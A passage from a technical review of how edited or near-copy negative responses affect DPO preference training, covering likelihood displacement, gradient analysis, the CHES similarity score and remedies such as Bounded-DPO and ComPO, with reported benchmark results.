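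Edits to text are discrete, so ε can't shrink smoothly towards zero. Ceylan and Gutmann's only test on discrete data used a single variable with two values, and ε was the probability of flipping it. A negative with no flip is an exact copy and provides no information, but a pair with a flip is fully informative however small ε is. Reducing ε therefore only increases the share of uninformative pairs, so the variance of the estimate grows only as 1/ε. By the same logic, changing one token in a response need not be a weak perturbation, because the effect depends on which token changes.

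The size of a change to a text also depends on how it is measured. In the sentence "The train leaves at 9.15 from platform 4," changing 9.15 to 9.51 alters a single number but would make a passenger miss the train. Rewriting the sentence as "Platform 4 is where you catch the 9.15" changes nearly all the wording but keeps the meaning. The first change is much smaller in the number of words edited but much larger in its effect on quality.

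Each editing method therefore has its own setting, and the settings aren't comparable. Feng and colleagues redraw 15% of tokens, a figure they call mainly heuristic, and truncation at a random point has no equivalent setting. To rank negatives of different kinds, they use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measure how closely its direction matches that of the original. This puts all the negatives on one scale, but the scale measures similarity, not correctness, so the wrong departure time could easily rank above the harmless rewording. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a way to measure the quality of response pairs, starts from the idea, illustrated in its opening figure, that ideal pairs have few noisy differences. On that view, a developer needs to measure both how much the responses in each pair differ and how much of that difference matters.

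Finally, hard negatives carry a risk in text generation that they don't carry in entity linking, where each phrase has one correct entry and every other entry is wrong. A question to a chatbot can have thousands of good answers, and the negatives that the model scores as most plausible are also the most likely to be as good as the preferred response, or better.

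## Analysis of gradients: why near-copies can make good responses less likely

Training a real network can depart from the optimum because the network uses the same parameters for every response. An update that makes one response less likely also affects others, especially similar ones, so training against a negative that closely resembles the preferred response can make the preferred response less likely too.

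### The effect of one training step

The gradient of a log-probability is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises it fastest, and the gradient's length measures how fast. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients for the preferred response and the negative. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

$$C\,(g_a - g_b), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(s(b) - s(a)\big)$$

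where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weight $C$ shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's lead in score grows.

A small step changes a log-probability by the inner product of the step with that log-probability's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use this to obtain

$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx C\big(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - g_a \cdot g_b\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(b) \approx C\big(g_a \cdot g_b - \lVert g_b\rVert^2\big)$$

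The margin between the preferred and negative responses grows by $C\lVert g_a - g_b\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response's log-probability changes by $C(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - g_a \cdot g_b)$, so it falls when $g_a \cdot g_b$ is larger than $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$. For example, suppose $g_a = (2, 0)$, $g_b = (3, 1)$ and $C = 0.1$. The squared lengths are 4 and 10 and the inner product is 6, so the preferred response's log-probability changes by 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.2 and the negative's by 0.1 × (6 − 10) = −0.4. Both responses become less likely, but the margin still grows by 0.2.

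Training can make the preferred response less likely only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the negative's is longer. Yuan and colleagues often found that the negative's gradient was longer. Unlikely text tends to have longer gradients, and training keeps making the negative less likely. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely. In their runs on a dataset of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise with Mistral 7B and fall with Llama-3 8B.

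### A pair that differs in one word

Suppose the preferred response is "The capital of France is Paris, on the Seine", the negative has "Lyon" instead of "Paris", and each word is one token.

The terms for the shared words before "Paris" cancel, as in the earlier examples of edited negatives. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on structured outputs, points out that DPO therefore doesn't train the model to make a shared word more likely, even when the model is unsure of it.

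The model gets the direct signal here because "Paris" and "Lyon" are alternatives in the same context. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the update changes the log-probability of "Paris" by $+0.7C$ and that of "Lyon" by $-1.3C$.

The words after the changed word appear in both responses, but in slightly different contexts. The network summarises each context in a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. One changed word usually alters the hidden state only a little, so an update for one context also affects the other. DPO pushes "Seine" up after "Paris" and down after "Lyon". If the hidden states and probabilities were identical, the two pushes would cancel. But Lyon is on the Rhône, so the model might give "Seine" a probability of 0.9 after "Paris" and only 0.6 after "Lyon". The push on a token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so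 the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.4. Because the downward push is larger, "Seine" becomes less likely in both contexts.

The table gives the changes in log-probability, treating all the alternatives to "Seine" as one token. The last row is for a hypothetical sentence that continues for 20 words with the same probabilities as "Seine".

| Position | Preferred response | Negative |
|---|---|---|
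| Shared words before the difference | 0 | 0 |
| The word that differs | +0.70 | −1.30 |
| Each shared word after it | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Total with 20 later words | −0.50 | −6.10 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any one-word difference if the later words are at least as likely after the preferred word as after the rejected one. They take this assumption from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024). According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed that DPO lowers the log-probability of preferred responses when the edit distance within pairs is small, meaning that a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. The breakdown by position also implies that the same edit should lower the preferred response's probability more when it comes early in the response than when it comes at the end. An editing rule that swaps two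 tokens will usually leave a long shared ending.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, using the wrong label as the negative example. The preferred response became more likely when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both labels were followed by "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". These results support the direction of the prediction better than its exact form, because the measured gradients implied that the preferred response should still have become more likely in the longer formats. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

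### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement benign if those other responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A simple example shows how the worse outcome can arise. A model has a vector for each token, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction −2 − (−3) = 1, which is towards "Yes". A move of one unit has this effect:

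| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 18 to 49, so the DPO loss falls, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, training each on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained probability. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" was harmless by comparison, because much of the probability went to variants such as "yes".

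Yuan and colleagues prove that training makes the preferred response more likely when both responses are single tokens. Their proof doesn't contradict these results, because it keeps the hidden states fixed and trains only the token vectors. In the example above, moving the hidden state makes the preferred response less likely.

Avoiding near-copies removes only one cause of displacement, because very different negatives can also displace probability. Pushing down an unlikely token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, one unit of downward push on the last changes them to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The middle token loses probability even though the update targeted the last one. In DPO this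 matters mainly after the two responses diverge, because in a shared context the upward push on the preferred token cancels the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to easy negatives.

### Measuring similarity inside the model

Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs cause the most displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

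$$\text{CHES} = H_a \cdot H_b - \lVert H_a \rVert^2$$

Here $H_a$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response, and $H_b$ is the same sum for the negative. The expression has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly for every model they tested. Preferred responses became much less likely in the high-scoring groups and more likely in the low-scoring ones. Edit distance did not predict displacement, since preferred responses became more likely in almost every group when pairs were ranked by it.

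This doesn't refute Pal and colleagues' observation about near-copies. UltraFeedback contains separately written answers, so even its most similar pairs probably differ in much more than a word or two. Edit distance also ignores where a change occurs and how the model represents it.

In the pairs with high scores, the negative was often the longer response. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a longer negative usually raises the score. A truncated negative should have a score below zero, since its hidden states are a subset of the preferred response's. The gradient leads to a similar prediction, because with truncation it only pushes up the probability of the missing text and pushes down that of the end marker. Truncation therefore shouldn't cause displacement the way a changed word does.

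### A safety-trained model that refused less

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers. A reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

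The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much as it lowered that of "Never" relative to "No". Training separately on pairs of compliant answers caused the same problem.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. The retained pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so in this case a developer could probably get much of the benefit by requiring each pair to contain one of each. The CHES score would be more useful when the relevant contrast is harder to specify.

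Filtering can change the optimum. The plain CHES score isn't symmetric, so a filter that uses it might keep a pair when the longer response wins but discard it when the shorter one wins, which would bias the ratio of wins to losses. Adjusting the score for length is meant to prevent this bias.

### When displacement is part of the target

Some displacement would occur even if training reached the optimum. Suppose again that the preferred responses are samples from the reference model. Then

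$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

so any change in the model's probabilities lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts earlier work that concluded from this that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. The conclusion holds only on average and only under that assumption about where the responses come from. If the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the average falls by 0.09 although the most common response gains.

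Won and colleagues argue that displacement can be a sign of useful learning. They rescale the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into a probability distribution and use it to describe what the preferences add to the reference model. If this distribution has higher entropy (is more spread out) than the reference model, they expect training to move probability away from the reference model's most likely responses. Preferred responses are often among those, so they become less likely. They expect this for preferences that combine many qualities, such as style, helpfulness and safety, but not for a single criterion such as factual accuracy.

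They estimated this entropy at 464 to 696 nats (units of information) for UltraFeedback, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro, the figures were 694 to 882, compared with 418. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses on both datasets. They then built a variant, DPO-PG, that makes preferred responses more likely without making negatives more likely. Mistral 7B trained with DPO-PG on Magpie-G27, another instruction dataset, won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% when trained with ordinary DPO. But DPO-PG did better on a set of eight question-answering benchmarks.

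The comparison is good evidence that preventing displacement can have a downside, but weaker evidence for the entropy explanation. Among the ordinary DPO models trained on Magpie-G27, the one with the highest entropy had the lowest win rate. The entropy of whole responses also tends to grow with their length, which may account for part of the difference. Razin and colleagues could make preferred responses more or less likely by choosing different pairs from one dataset, which an explanation based on the dataset's general purpose doesn't predict. Both mechanisms could be at work, one affecting the optimum and the other the path towards it.

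### Remedies that change the path or the optimum

At the DPO optimum, the push from pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ balances the push from pairs in which $b$ beats $a$. A remedy that changes both pushes in the same way keeps this balance, so it affects only the path training takes to the optimum. For example, Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by its norm, so that the negative's gradient can't dominate. Most other remedies change both the path and the optimum. One-way edits have no finite optimum, so only the path matters for them.

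The simplest remedy is to add $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a)$ to the loss, so that raising the probability of the preferred response lowers the loss. This changes the optimum unless DPO's optimum already matches the distribution of preferred responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term's gradient with respect to $\log\pi_\theta(a)$ is at least ten times as large as DPO's. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

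Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the score difference only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty changes the optimum if DPO's own optimum makes any preferred response less likely than the reference model does. But when the pairs don't determine the total probability of the responses, the penalty can simply select a better model from among those that minimise the DPO loss.

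Cho and colleagues instead limit how much lowering the negative's probability can reduce the loss. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces $\pi_\theta(b)$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(b) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$. With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so at β = 0.1 lowering the negative can add at most 0.07 to the score difference. They prove that, for a single pair whose loss never rises, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. With many pairs, the loss on one pair can rise while the average loss falls, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

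Bounded-DPO also changes the optimum when preferences are mixed. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one is preferred three times out of four. With β = 1, DPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 0.75, while Bounded-DPO's optimum with λ = 0.5 gives it about 0.71.

Cho and colleagues compared these losses on Qwen2.5 models using IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

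| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO had the best result in every column, but the small differences in the table could easily be noise. Each figure comes from a single training run, and one percentage point on IFEval is only about five of its 541 prompts.

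Other methods reduce the conflict token by token. *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps every pair but adjusts the penalty on each rejected token according to how much its gradient overlaps with those of preferred responses. This treats the two sides of a pair differently, so it generally changes the optimum. Ignoring shared tokens seems too crude. When *TD-DPO* (2026) did this on both sides of each pair, its main score on a test of excessive agreement with users fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the model's outputs became longer and more repetitive.

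Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a penalty on a third response, the one the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The squeezing effect would tend to send probability to such a response, but Sun doesn't measure displacement. The penalty applies only while the model gives the negative a higher probability than the preferred response. Once it switches off for every pair, the ordinary DPO loss remains, so it can leave the optimum alone. But long responses have low probabilities, so it may never switch off for pairs with a much longer preferred response. (Sun calls the method DPOP, an abbreviation that other papers use for DPO-Positive.)

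On AlpacaEval 2, Sun's method raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 41.84% to 46.35% with Llama-3-8B and from 66.90% to 78.22% with Gemma-2-9B. Sun chose the settings by their scores on this benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Sun also acknowledges that the penalised response may be acceptable.

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the DPO loss on difficult pairs. It first trains with DPO on pairs whose two responses have log-probabilities that differ by more than 3 under the reference model. For the remaining pairs, it tests 1,600 to 1,800 random changes to the network's output layer to see whether each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the negative. It then moves the parameters towards the changes that pass and away from those that fail. The formulas for DPO's optimum don't apply to this second stage, because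 it minimises no explicit loss.

With only 100 of these pairs, the best of five runs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 35.79% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.59% for DPO on all the data. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on that test but fell from 14.4% to 10.5% on Arena-Hard. Peter Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Arena-Hard favours longer answers. The direct effect on displacement was small. In one Llama run, the preferred response became about 3% more likely and the negative about 10% less likely. Results for Mistral were mixed.

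Their follow-up, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), applies the test to batch averages, so an individual preferred response can still become less likely. It adds an online version that samples from the current model and takes smaller steps when the model has drifted far from the reference.

Both papers prove that a basic version of the method converges, but the proof assumes a hidden measure of quality that improves exactly when the log-probability of the preferred response rises and that of the negative falls. No such measure can exist if the model can change the two log-probabilities freely. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2 and the negative's rises by 1. Neither this change nor its reverse counts as an improvement, so quality must stay the same. The same is true if they then fall by 1 and 2 respectively. But together the two changes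 raise the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and lower the negative's by 1, which should count as an improvement. The case for ComPO therefore depends on its benchmark results.

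## Controlled experiments: negatives made by altering the preferred response

In *Contrastive Estimation*, Smith and Eisner (2005) trained a model to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, using only unlabelled text and a dictionary of the possible labels for each word. They trained it to give each real sentence a higher probability than a set of slightly edited copies, which served as the negatives. The model labelled 74.7% of the ambiguous words correctly when the edits swapped two adjacent words, but only 59.9% when they deleted one word. The standard method, which used no negatives, reached 60.9%. Smith and Eisner explain that deleting a word often does little damage, so the model learns little from rejecting the result.

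They also tried using every string of the same length as a negative. This worked better at first (78.9%), but it relied heavily on the dictionary. When they removed the entries for rare words and let the model use spelling as a clue, it labelled 73.6% of all words correctly at its best setting, compared with 89.5% for word swaps. A swapped sentence contains the same words as the original, so the model can't tell them apart by word choice and has to learn about word order. The ratio $p/q$ leads to the same prediction for features. Each word is equally common in the real sentences and the negatives, so only word-order features can gain a score.

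Later work used edits that imitate real system errors. In *Entity-Aware Language Model as an Unsupervised Reranker*, Rasooli and Parthasarathy (2018) tried to improve how a voice assistant chooses among possible transcriptions of a music request. They replaced words with similar-sounding ones, turning "jim dandy's near me" into "gym dandies near me", and kept the five most fluent of 30 edited copies. Combined with an ordinary language model, their system got 11.12% of words wrong, compared with 11.56% for the language model alone. They note that noise-contrastive estimation would have required a well-defined probability for every negative, which is hard to calculate when several words change at once. Their method, like DPO, does not correct for that probability.

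### Four kinds of negatives on the same data

Feng and colleagues compared four kinds of negatives for training language models to follow instructions:

- continuations that the model wrote itself
- responses to other prompts
- copies of the preferred response with 15% of the tokens redrawn
- truncated copies of the preferred response

The experiments used GPT2-XL and OpenLlama-3B, trained on half of Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 instructions with responses. Both models first trained for 2,000 steps to imitate the dataset's responses, then continued with the contrastive loss at β = 5. For 1,000 test instructions, GPT-3.5 compared the models' answers with the dataset's.

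In most runs, each preferred response had 11 negatives. The runs with altered responses used three responses to other prompts, five copies of the preferred response with redrawn tokens, and three truncated copies. Some runs also ranked the negatives by similarity to the preferred response, using the numerical text representations described earlier. The table shows the results for OpenLlama-3B.

| Training | Extra steps | Win rate |
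|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 200 | 0.505 |
| Imitation only | 1,000 | 0.522 |
| Model-written negatives, unranked | 200 | 0.56 |
| Model-written negatives, ranked | 200 | 0.643 |
| Mixture of altered negatives, unranked | 1,000 | 0.576 |
| Mixture of altered negatives, ranked | 1,000 | 0.608 |
| The same, averaged with the imitation model | 1,000 | 0.620 |
| DPO with one unhelpful GPT-3.5 answer | 1,000 | 0.555 |

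Each parameter of the averaged model is 90% of the contrastive model's value plus 10% of the imitation model's. Feng and colleagues tried several proportions, and the best result was 0.620.

Most of the apparent advantage of model-written negatives comes from the ranking. Compared with imitation for the same number of steps, unranked model-written negatives added 5.5 percentage points and the unranked mixture added 5.4. Ranking added another 8.3 points for the model-written negatives and 3.2 for the mixture. With 1,000 test instructions, a difference of less than about four points could be chance, so the unranked results are no reason to prefer either source.

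Ranking also compares the negatives with each other. An order among 12 responses implies 66 pairwise comparisons, and only 11 of them involve the preferred response. In the other 55, the negative more similar to the preferred response counts as better. These comparisons therefore depend on the network that measures similarity, and not only on how the negatives were made. Ranking may have helped less with the mixture because much of the order there merely separates one kind of negative from another.

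The differences were smaller with GPT2-XL. Imitation scored 0.471, ranked model-written negatives scored 0.506, and the ranked mixture scored between 0.476 and 0.487, depending on the averaging. DPO scored only 0.383, although it had scored higher than imitation with the larger model.

In the only test that isolates the three kinds of altered negatives, Feng and colleagues trained OpenLlama-3B for 200 steps with four negatives per response, all of the same kind and always ranked. Responses to other prompts and truncated copies performed about equally well, and both did slightly better than copies with redrawn tokens.

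The optimum formula gives a different target for each kind of negative. Using several independent negatives instead of one doesn't change the target, and β = 5 means that the ratio $p/q$ is raised to the power of only 1/5. These are the targets without ranking:

| Negatives | Predicted target |
|---|---|
| Model-written | Moves part of the way from the reference model towards the dataset's responses |
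| Responses to other prompts | Favours responses that suit their own prompt better than other prompts |
| Redrawn tokens | Corrects individual word choices, but only as a compromise when several tokens change |
| Truncated copies | Makes early endings less likely, with no finite optimum |

For example, when the negatives are responses to other prompts, a response that is 32 times as common for its own prompt as for prompts in general doubles in weight, since 32^(1/5) = 2. A stock phrase that is equally common for every prompt gains no weight.

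When redrawing changes only one token, the score compares how often people and the model use that token in the context, much as it does with model-written negatives. But the words after it were written to follow the original token and may no longer fit. The model can then distinguish the negative by its incoherence, which could explain why these copies gave slightly worse results.

The formula only partly fits the results. A model that wrote exactly like the dataset's authors would win about half of its comparisons with them, so unranked model-written negatives should lead to a win rate of about 0.5, but the measured rate was 0.56. One likely reason is that the models always chose the most probable next token, which can give a better answer than a typical sample. The formula does not cover the ranked result of 0.643, because ranking adds another target.

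The experiment also can't show which negatives are best for current models. Both models tested are old and weak by today's standards. The number of training steps differed between the main runs, and DPO used one negative per response while the other methods used 11. Feng and colleagues also don't report answer lengths, which matter because truncated negatives encourage longer answers, and model judges often score longer answers higher.

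Their second task was to continue Wikipedia articles from the first 15% of the text, with the endings of four other articles as negatives. The contrastive model won 45.5% of comparisons and the imitation model 50.8%. Averaging the two, with 90% of the weight on imitation, raised the win rate to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the negatives were too noisy because the model saw so little of each article. Yet on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, the contrastive model scored 0.610 and the imitation model 0.524. Neither result contradicts the formula, because training with such negatives aims to match an ending to its beginning, which doesn't guarantee a better continuation.

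### Swapping two tokens

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues tested a very simple edit in their work on MC-PO: they switched two randomly chosen tokens in a copy of the preferred response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt. The top response was the preferred one. They removed the second-best because it might be just as good, and added the edited copy to the other five to form a pool of possible negatives for each prompt.

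They then trained three models, each with a different method of picking the negative. The table shows each model's win rate against GPT-4, averaged over three training runs.

| Negative | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always the swapped copy | 1.08% | 3.17% |
| Random choice from the pool | 23.62% | 50.51% |
| MC-PO's choice from the pool | 28.98% | 58.09% |

Training against the swapped copy left the model almost unusable, and even occasional use seems to have been harmful. When the negative was chosen at random, it was the swapped copy in about one pair in six, and the AlpacaEval score was ten points lower than the 33.74% that random choice achieved without swapped copies.

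The optimum formula does not predict this. For a symmetric edit like this one, the formula gives the target $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$, which favours the responses people prefer. In practice the edit is applied in only one direction, so the loss has no finite optimum, and the pairs do not determine the total probability of good responses. A model could therefore have a very low loss on these pairs and still produce nonsense.

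If the model had learned nothing useful, it should have performed about as well as before training, so a win rate of 1% suggests that training damaged it. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues attribute the low win rate to the small edit distance, citing the finding that DPO can make the preferred response less likely when the edit distance is small. This likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since a swap at random positions usually leaves many shared words after the first change. But they don't report the probabilities of the preferred responses in this test, so they haven't confirmed it.

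MC-PO probably did better than random choice because it came to select the swapped copies less often. Training soon makes their scrambled text less likely, which lowers its score and therefore its chance of being chosen as the negative.

### Small errors in mathematics

Small edits can also help. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) improved mathematical reasoning with RISE, a method that inserts mistakes into correct solutions. They had found that about three quarters of a model's mathematical errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a missing term.

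RISE samples five solutions to each problem from a model and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one, judging them by their final answers. The same model then edits each step of the correct solution to insert a specified type of error, changing around ten tokens. For example, it might change "3 × 14 = 42" to "3 × 14 = 48". Training uses both the complete solutions and a few of the edited steps.

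The table shows accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, including the results when Kaishuai Xu and colleagues left out one component at a time.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Full RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Without edited steps | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
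| Without complete solutions | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Training on edited steps alone worked about as well as training on the model's real mistakes, and training on both worked slightly better. The edited steps were therefore useful, though they added at most 1.7 points to what DPO achieved with complete solutions.

Several differences from the token-swap test could explain why these edits helped:

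Putting a wrong number in a calculation changes the meaning of the response and produces a mistake the model really makes. A competent model already avoids scrambled text, so it learns little from a copy made by swapping parts of the response. Having the model edit its own solution probably helps too. Kaishuai Xu and colleagues argue that the model can identify the tokens where it is likely to go wrong.

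**The pairs are short.** Each edited pair contains a single step, and the prompt includes the correct earlier steps. Few shared words usually follow the error, so the gradient analysis predicts less displacement than for a change early in a long response.

RISE's loss includes a term that raises the probability of a correct response whenever it falls below its starting value. Removing this term lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so it can't be the main reason the method worked. But that run still trained on complete solutions as well as edited steps. No run left out the term and trained on edited steps alone, though that would have been the closest match to the token-swap test.

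RISE also filters the pairs, but it keeps the ones with the smallest edit distance. If a small edit distance were itself harmful, this filter should have made the results worse. The filter more likely removes pairs in which the model rewrote the whole step instead of inserting one error. Together, the two experiments suggest that what an edit changes, and where, matters more than its size.

The optimum formula predicts fewer errors of the inserted types. The editing procedure introduces these errors but almost never corrects them, so the score of accurate steps grows without limit. To test whether such errors became rarer, Kaishuai Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the first error in each wrong solution. They checked 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 46. Consistent with this prediction, RISE reduced substitution errors and missing terms, while DPO on complete solutions alone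 did not. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common than before training, which also fits the prediction because the edits didn't target them.

They also tested whether varying the type of error helps. A random mixture of error types gave 59.9% on MATH, compared with 58.6% to 59.0% when one type dominated. This agrees with the rule that negatives should cover everything the model needs to learn, but the difference is small. Adding more edited steps per problem didn't reliably help. With Qwen2-7B, accuracy fell when there was more than one. With Llama-3.1-8B, which writes solutions with more steps, it peaked at three.

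The benefits extended somewhat beyond mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2-7B's score rose from 43.9% to 47.5% with RISE and to 45.1% with DPO on complete solutions alone. This suggests the model learned more than just how to avoid particular wrong numbers.

### Improving the worse response

A developer can also start with a flawed response and correct it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method CLAIR. The model being trained writes a response, which becomes the negative, and a stronger model revises it to produce the preferred response. In one of the paper's examples, the revision corrects the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three and keeps most of the surrounding text.

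They compared it with three other datasets that used the same 32,000 prompts. In two of them, a judge chose between two responses, which came from the model being trained in one dataset and from other models in the other. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo also made the revisions for CLAIR, so comparing CLAIR with Stronger Preferred shows the effect of revising a response instead of replacing it.

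On average, a response and its revision shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 39% for two samples from the model and 24% for Stronger Preferred. The revised pairs differed by more than 1,100 characters, so CLAIR doesn't test what happens when a preferred response and its negative differ in only one word.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several losses. One was APO-zero, which separately raises the preferred response's score and lowers the negative's, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 18 stages of training, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

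| Dataset | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| Judge, model's own responses | +0.56 | +2.71 | +0.02 | +2.19 |
| Judge, other models' responses | −0.74 | +2.85 | −1.99 | +1.26 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |

CLAIR had a clear lead only with APO-zero. Its best single stage gained 7.65 points on the June version, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present as their main result. With DPO, CLAIR did no better than the judged pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the best result came from having a judge choose between the model's own responses. The experiment therefore supports revision only when it is combined with a suitable loss.

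The failure of Stronger Preferred fits the formula for DPO's optimum well. The negatives are samples from the reference model, so DPO with β = 1 would train the model to imitate GPT-4 Turbo. But the experiment used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio of the two models' probabilities to the tenth power. If GPT-4 Turbo uses an uncommon phrase twice as often as Llama, the target makes that phrase about a thousand times as likely relative to the alternatives. DPO should therefore exaggerate every difference between the two models, including irrelevant ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses doesn't exaggerate these differences, and it raised average accuracy by 0.49 points on the June version and 2.73 on the August version.

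A revision keeps much of the original response, so a larger share of the differences that the model exaggerates should be real improvements. CLAIR should therefore do better than Stronger Preferred with DPO, and it did. This doesn't explain why CLAIR beat the other datasets only with APO-zero. The formula for DPO's optimum doesn't apply to APO-zero, whose average loss for a response with score $s$ is $(q-p)\,\sigma(s)$. Minimising this loss raises the score of any response that is more common among the preferred responses than among the negatives, however small the difference. The measured scores suggest another reason. With DPO, the scores of both responses eventually fell, while APO-zero kept the preferred response's score high. This matters most when the preferred responses are better than what the model would otherwise write, as they usually are after a revision.

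### Controlled degradation

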